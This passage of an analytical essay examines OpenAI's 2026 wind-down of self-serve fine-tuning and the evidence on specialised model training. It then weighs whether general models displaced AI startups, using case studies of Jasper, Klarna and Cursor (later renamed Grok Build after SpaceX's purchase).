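OpenAI's sales guide from that year, *AI in the Enterprise*, gave different advice. "Customize and fine-tune your models" is one of its seven lessons for companies, and it compares a standard GPT model to a suit bought in a shop and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one. The two positions are compatible, because the guide was about what worked in 2025 and Altman was describing a distant ideal. But a company that took a year to act on the guide would have found fine-tuning closed to new customers.

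### The closure

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI published this schedule:

| Date | Who can no longer train a new model |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. For some customers that was only months away, because OpenAI had already scheduled the removal of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models for 23 October 2026. o4-mini was the only model publicly available for reinforcement fine-tuning, so that method would also end on that date, more than two months earlier than it otherwise would have.

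*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting was now "cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

Some customers disagreed. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one wrote that general models were never accurate enough for every profession. Another used a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters and found that prompts and retrieval could not keep a personality consistent. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Others in the thread complained that new models cost more,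 not less, and guessed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was short of computing power. OpenAI did not mention a shortage.

OpenAI still offers some ways to specialise its models. Its update to the April 2024 announcement announces the closure of the fine-tuning platform but keeps the description of the custom models programme, though this is weak evidence of how many customers the programme still accepts. Some developers may also be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date. Everyone else can customise a model through the context they give it. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes workers using GPTs and Projects, a similar ChatGPT feature, for repeated multi-step tasks.

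### Testing OpenAI's reason

OpenAI published no usage figures to support its claim that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. Even if demand did fall, OpenAI had helped to reduce it. When it announced the closure, customers could tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025, according to the developer who asked about wasted money. A company choosing between tuning GPT-4.1 and prompting GPT-5.5 was therefore also choosing between an older model and a newer one. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to let customers tune its best models, and no one has shown that they would not have wanted to tune GPT-5.5.

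Two comparisons from 2026 show what specialised training can still add. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tested Olava Extract, a relatively small model trained for legal work, against five commercial frontier systems. The models extracted 26 kinds of information from 24 contracts that had not been used in training, and legal professionals had labelled the 508 correct answers. Olava Extract beat all five systems on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed extractions. It scored 0.812 when every kind of information counted equally and 0.842 when every answer counted equally. It also cost 78 to 97 percent less to run than the frontier systems.

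The study tested only 24 contracts, and the savings don't include the cost of training. It also predates the low-priced GPT-6 Luna. Still, extracting fixed fields from contracts is the kind of work OpenAI's email was referring to when it mentioned formats, and the prompted frontier models were neither better nor cheaper in this test.

Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* isolates the effect of training more cleanly, though with a large model. Harvey and the company Applied Compute took GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and trained it with reinforcement learning on long legal assignments, such as reading the documents for an acquisition and writing a memo on the risks. They tested it on 180 assignments with about 10,000 marking criteria, using the same tools and automatic grader for every model.

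Training raised the share of criteria that GLM-5.1 met from 85.3 to 91.3 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The share of assignments in which it met every criterion rose from 5.9 to only 12.6 percent, still behind Opus 4.8. A law firm would care more about the second measure, since a partner has to find and fix whatever is missing. Harvey also designed the benchmark, so the result is better evidence of the value of training than of which model a firm should buy.

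Neither comparison includes a model tuned on OpenAI's platform. Together they make "cheaper and faster" look too broad a claim about prompting. It probably holds for the property manager, who has a few hundred messages a month and could now get her one-line format from a short instruction, but is much less likely to hold for a company that extracts the same fields from a million documents. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a tuned model with only 360 million weights can identify a relationship stated in a text in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor, with no API fees. However, the frontier models in that study got instructions but no examples, which is weaker prompting than a careful customer would use.

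OpenAI also seems to have been cutting back its developer products. In June 2026 it announced the end of Agent Builder, of its platform for testing models, and of reusable stored prompts. None of these tools alters a model's weights, so better instruction-following can't fully explain the cuts.

### A contradiction, a complement or a stopgap

OpenAI's 2024 forecast is the best evidence that its customisation business contradicted its bet on general models. OpenAI told companies that nearly all of them would develop customised models, but two years later it stopped selling most of them a way to train one. A customer who tuned GPT-4 to make up for its weaknesses was making the bet that Altman warned startups against in the month of the forecast.

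Yet every model OpenAI customised began as a general one. Harvey needed GPT-4's reasoning to make use of the case law. On this view, customisation let the general model handle tasks it could not yet do on its own, and brought in revenue from them. It did little to improve the general model, because OpenAI had promised not to train other models on customers' data. A company that puts 90 percent of its effort into one model has an obvious reason to drop such a service when it needs staff or computing power elsewhere.

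OpenAI, in its explanation, and Altman, with the word "compromise", both in effect describe fine-tuning as a stopgap. They are largely right about format and tone, but less so about cost and about long professional tasks where general models still leave things out. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) adds that the labs' models may be getting less general in one respect, because the labs train them for a handful of uses and for the labs' own harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Customers with other uses in mind now have fewer ways to correct for that.

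Sawers notes that customers who still want to change a model's weights can use the managed fine-tuning that Google and Anthropic offer through cloud services. He also cites Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, who thinks the market has split into a few companies that train models more than ever and a majority that improve only the prompts, tools and tests around them.

In August 2026 Harvey introduced Tenet, its own version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips and used around 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out assignments as the original Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, and came second overall. Its scores on tests of legal knowledge held steady. Harvey had paid for legal knowledge in 2024, but it trained Tenet to work through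 a file of documents and produce finished work. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, and Tenet is meant to take over work that Harvey had been sending to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*.

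## What happened to startups built on OpenAI's models

Harvey stayed in business after general models overtook its own system, so a startup can lose its technical lead and keep its customers. Altman was warning about losing the customers too. The clearest evidence for his warning would be users leaving a product soon after a stronger model comes out and doing the same job with that model. If a product mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses and keeps growing after they shrink, that would be the clearest evidence against it. A company that grows because better models let its product do more supports the other half of what Altman said.

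Many startups fail whatever OpenAI does, which makes it hard to assign blame. It helps to know where a startup's customers went, because its revenue falls by the same amount whatever their reason for leaving. Suppose a company that summarises meetings loses half its subscribers in the months after a model release. If they now paste their transcripts into ChatGPT, OpenAI probably took them. If they switched to a cheaper competitor, or to a summary feature in their video-call software, the company lost them to ordinary competition. If they stopped summarising meetings altogether, they never needed the product much.

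### Jasper after ChatGPT

Jasper sold a copywriting service, which Altman remembered as the only kind of real business built on GPT-3. According to Contrary Research, the founders' previous company, which made widgets to add social credibility to websites, stalled in October 2020. They laid off half the team, started exploring GPT-3 and founded Jasper the next year.

Jasper's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) had grown 70 percent to $72 million by November 2022, according to *AI writing goes enterprise* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Many of Jasper's early customers were freelancers who did not speak English as a first language. They used Jasper to generate copy, which they resold at a markup on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr.

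OpenAI launched ChatGPT that same month. Customers paying Jasper about $50 a month moved to ChatGPT, which was free, or $20 for the paid version. Sacra puts the gross margin on this kind of service at 60 percent, so a $50 subscription cost roughly $20 to supply. Jasper would have had to give up its entire margin to match OpenAI's paid price, and it could not match the free version.

In 2023 Jasper cut its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30 percent and laid off staff, according to Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows*. The company also lowered the internal value of its shares to a price that implied a total valuation of about $1.2 billion.

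Jasper's case is the closest of the three to a steamrolling, though a rival product did more of the damage than a better model did. Developers had been able to buy access to GPT-3 through the API for two years without hurting Jasper. The freelancers left when OpenAI offered them a chat box directly at a lower price. The model behind it had also improved, making Jasper's templates less necessary, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. Ordinary competition also played a part. Sacra's *Startups Pivot to Enterprise Workflows*, a summary that appears to be machine-written, mentions copycats and the AI features that Notion and others added to their software.

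All of this happened before Altman made his forecast in April 2024, so it can't be used as evidence that the forecast came true. He may well have been thinking of companies like Jasper.

Jasper survived by changing customers. EMARKETER's *What should marketers know about Jasper?* quotes its co-founder Dave Rogenmoser describing a shift from a writing assistant to an "AI copilot for marketing teams". In February 2024, Contrary Research counted more than 100,000 teams using Jasper, which drew on other models besides GPT-4. Little can be inferred about revenue from a count of teams, but it does show that Jasper was still in business fifteen months after ChatGPT launched.

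### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an OpenAI customer rather than an application startup. In the 20VC interview, Lightcap accepted it as an example of a company that gains from better models. Klarna had just announced that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The average resolution time was under two minutes, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 agents and hoped to shrink from 5,000 employees to 2,000 as people left, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*.

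Klarna reported these numbers itself, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had said he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". If 700 agents split 2.3 million chats, each would handle about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of the working day. Even if agents handle several chats at once, many of these were probably quick questions. People still handled another 1.15 million chats a month.

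In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) compared this with his earlier opinion that AI could already do every job humans do. He now promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna had never stopped using human staff, although headlines presented the move as a return to them. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was still outsourcing work to a "few thousand human agents". It adds that Siemiatkowski hoped to replace them with people logging in remotely, in what he called an "Uber-type of setup". The AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna also said that response times had improved by 82 percent since launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent.

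The unchanged two-thirds matters more to Lightcap's claim than the new hires do. OpenAI released several stronger models between February 2024 and May 2025, including GPT-4o and o3, yet the assistant's share of the work stayed about the same. Klarna gained a great deal from adopting a general model but, at least on this measure, not much from the improvements that followed. It may have gained more later. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, another apparently machine-written summary, puts the assistant's output in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents, about a fifth more than at launch, though growth in customer numbers would also raise that figure.

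OpenAI's models helped Klarna, and Klarna's trouble with quality was an ordinary management mistake. The company was never much exposed to the danger Altman described, because its customers come for payments and credit, which a better language model does not provide by itself. For the same reason, its financial results are little evidence of its assistant's value. *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Klarna made $1.01 billion in revenue and reduced its loss but missed profit expectations. Support costs are only one of many things that affect such figures.

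### Cursor, from customer to competitor

Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor with built-in AI. Altman reportedly praised it in November 2024. It is the strongest example for the optimistic side of his argument, because it improved with nearly every model release. Cursor (2026) describes how the editor went from completing a programmer's next few lines to running "AI teammates" that take on whole pieces of work.

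Cursor's revenue rose from $1 million to $1 billion in two years, according to Walker's *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years* (2025). Sacra's *Cursor* estimates that it was earning at a yearly rate of $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 and $4 billion by May 2026, with large companies providing about 60 percent. The firmest number comes from a financial filing by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which bought Cursor that summer. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the filing lists $608 million in revenue from Cursor between 14 August and the end of September, a pace of about $4.6 billion a year.

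These figures are revenue, and Cursor has to pay for the models its customers use, but they still rule out the simplest version of the warning. By the end of 2025 Cursor was competing with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and in March 2026 OpenAI merged its coding models into its general ones. By Sacra's estimates, Cursor's revenue still more than tripled between the end of 2025 and May 2026.

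Cursor began as a pure application company but now offers its own model, Composer. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI business to speed up its model training. SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice what investors had valued it at six months earlier.

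Cursor said that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, and pass the savings on to customers. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that by then Cursor was already shipping Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI team in July. Joining SpaceX was sensible for a company whose main suppliers were also its main competitors. It also put the most successful of the three startups inside a company that trains general models.

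On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

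The ban on new models might have hurt Cursor sooner than the shutoff, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The editor would have stayed useful, since programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in it by paying OpenAI directly for API access.

Codex stood to gain from the cutoff, but OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason. Its stated reason is still plausible because it had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, competed with it for part of that time, and acted only when Musk's company took Cursor over. OpenAI also gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

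OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that includes Astra and adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now carries the whole GPT-6 family.

SpaceX had already changed Cursor's name to Grok Build that week, although the product still offers models from other companies. Ehsan (2026) argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used, and that the new name puts this neutrality in doubt. If customers leave over the name, it will be because of the sale rather than any new ability of a general model.

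### A founder's rebuttal, two years later

Eric Olson runs Consensus, a startup whose AI searches scientific papers. In August 2024, when OpenAI was about to enter search, he responded to Altman in Fortune with *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups* (Olson, 2024). He conceded that some companies would be steamrolled, giving Jasper as an example, but he expected far fewer than most people did. He had an obvious interest in persuading customers and investors of this.

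Olson argued that nearly every company starts as a thin wrapper around someone else's technology and has to add design, features and services. Salesforce began on an Oracle database, and Delta flies Boeing's planes. Cursor fits this pattern, since it began with autocompletion and now runs large groups of coding agents. But OpenAI, unlike Boeing, competes with the companies it supplies. It sells ChatGPT to Jasper's customers and Codex to Cursor's. Expanding its product also became very expensive for Cursor, which wanted more computing power than it had and sold itself to a company that could supply it, an offer few founders will get.

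He also thought that AI made it easy to build something good enough, but that a great product still depended on taste, knowledge of customers and thousands of lines of code for unusual situations. His example was Perplexity, an AI search startup whose users, he said, preferred it to Google's AI summaries, though he gave no figures. Klarna's experience supports his distinction between a cheap answer and a good one. His point about code is much less true now. When SpaceX renamed Cursor, it also released a rewritten version of the window where programmers direct their agents. A small team using AI agents finished the rewrite in weeks instead of the expected months, 凤凰网 reports. A competitor can also use agents to copy a well-made product. And people admired Jasper's product, but many customers gave it up for a plain chat box at less than half the price.

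His last argument was that people prefer a tool made for their problem, and that large companies neglect small markets. He quoted Nat Friedman, an investor in Consensus, who said that offices hire a janitor service, not "a generic labor service". The writing tool Jenni is a good example. According to Sacra's summary of the copywriting market, it escaped Jasper's fate by focusing on academic writing and offering citation and research features that general chatbots handled less well.

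Specialising did not protect Jasper, though, because ChatGPT could already write marketing copy. It also did not keep competitors away from Cursor once coding became a huge market. Olson expected startups to win a niche and then expand, but expansion takes them into markets OpenAI cares about. His argument is strongest for founders content to stay fairly small, which is awkward for those who have taken venture capital.

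### Beyond the well-known companies

Jasper, Klarna and Cursor are easy to study because each became large enough for journalists and analysts to follow. A founder who closes an app with 300 subscribers rarely issues a press release, and nobody estimates the app's revenue. Even Jasper is unusual among startups that declined, because it had been valued at over a billion dollars. The firms that track startups add to this bias toward prominent companies. Sacra studies private companies that investors might want to own, and Walker's employer, Carta, sells software that startups use to manage their shares. Walker wrote that Cursor's growth was unprecedented in the history of technology, so it is a poor guide to what founders can expect.

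In 2025 Fortune cited an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it benefits when companies decide they need help, though it gains nothing from making AI look disappointing. The survey covers projects inside businesses, whether or not they were bought from a startup. If it is roughly right, many application companies have customers with a good reason to cancel even if OpenAI never releases another model, and some failures that founders blame on OpenAI will have started with those customers' poor returns.

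SpaceX's accounts allow a rough comparison between an application, Cursor, and the model and computing businesses beneath it. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cursor contributed 8 percent of that in 48 days. At the same rate over the whole quarter, it would have contributed about a seventh of a slightly larger total. The rest included Grok and leases of computing power. SpaceX wants to impress shareholders, but it must report these numbers to a regulator, so they are more reliable than a startup's announcement. However, SpaceX is a single company with exceptionally large data centres, and revenue from leasing chips is not the same as profit.

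To test Altman's warning fairly, researchers would start with every startup that was using OpenAI's API in April 2024, including little-known ones, and ask their former customers what they use now. OpenAI could track the startups more easily than anyone else because it can see which accounts stopped sending requests and whether they stopped soon after it released a new model.
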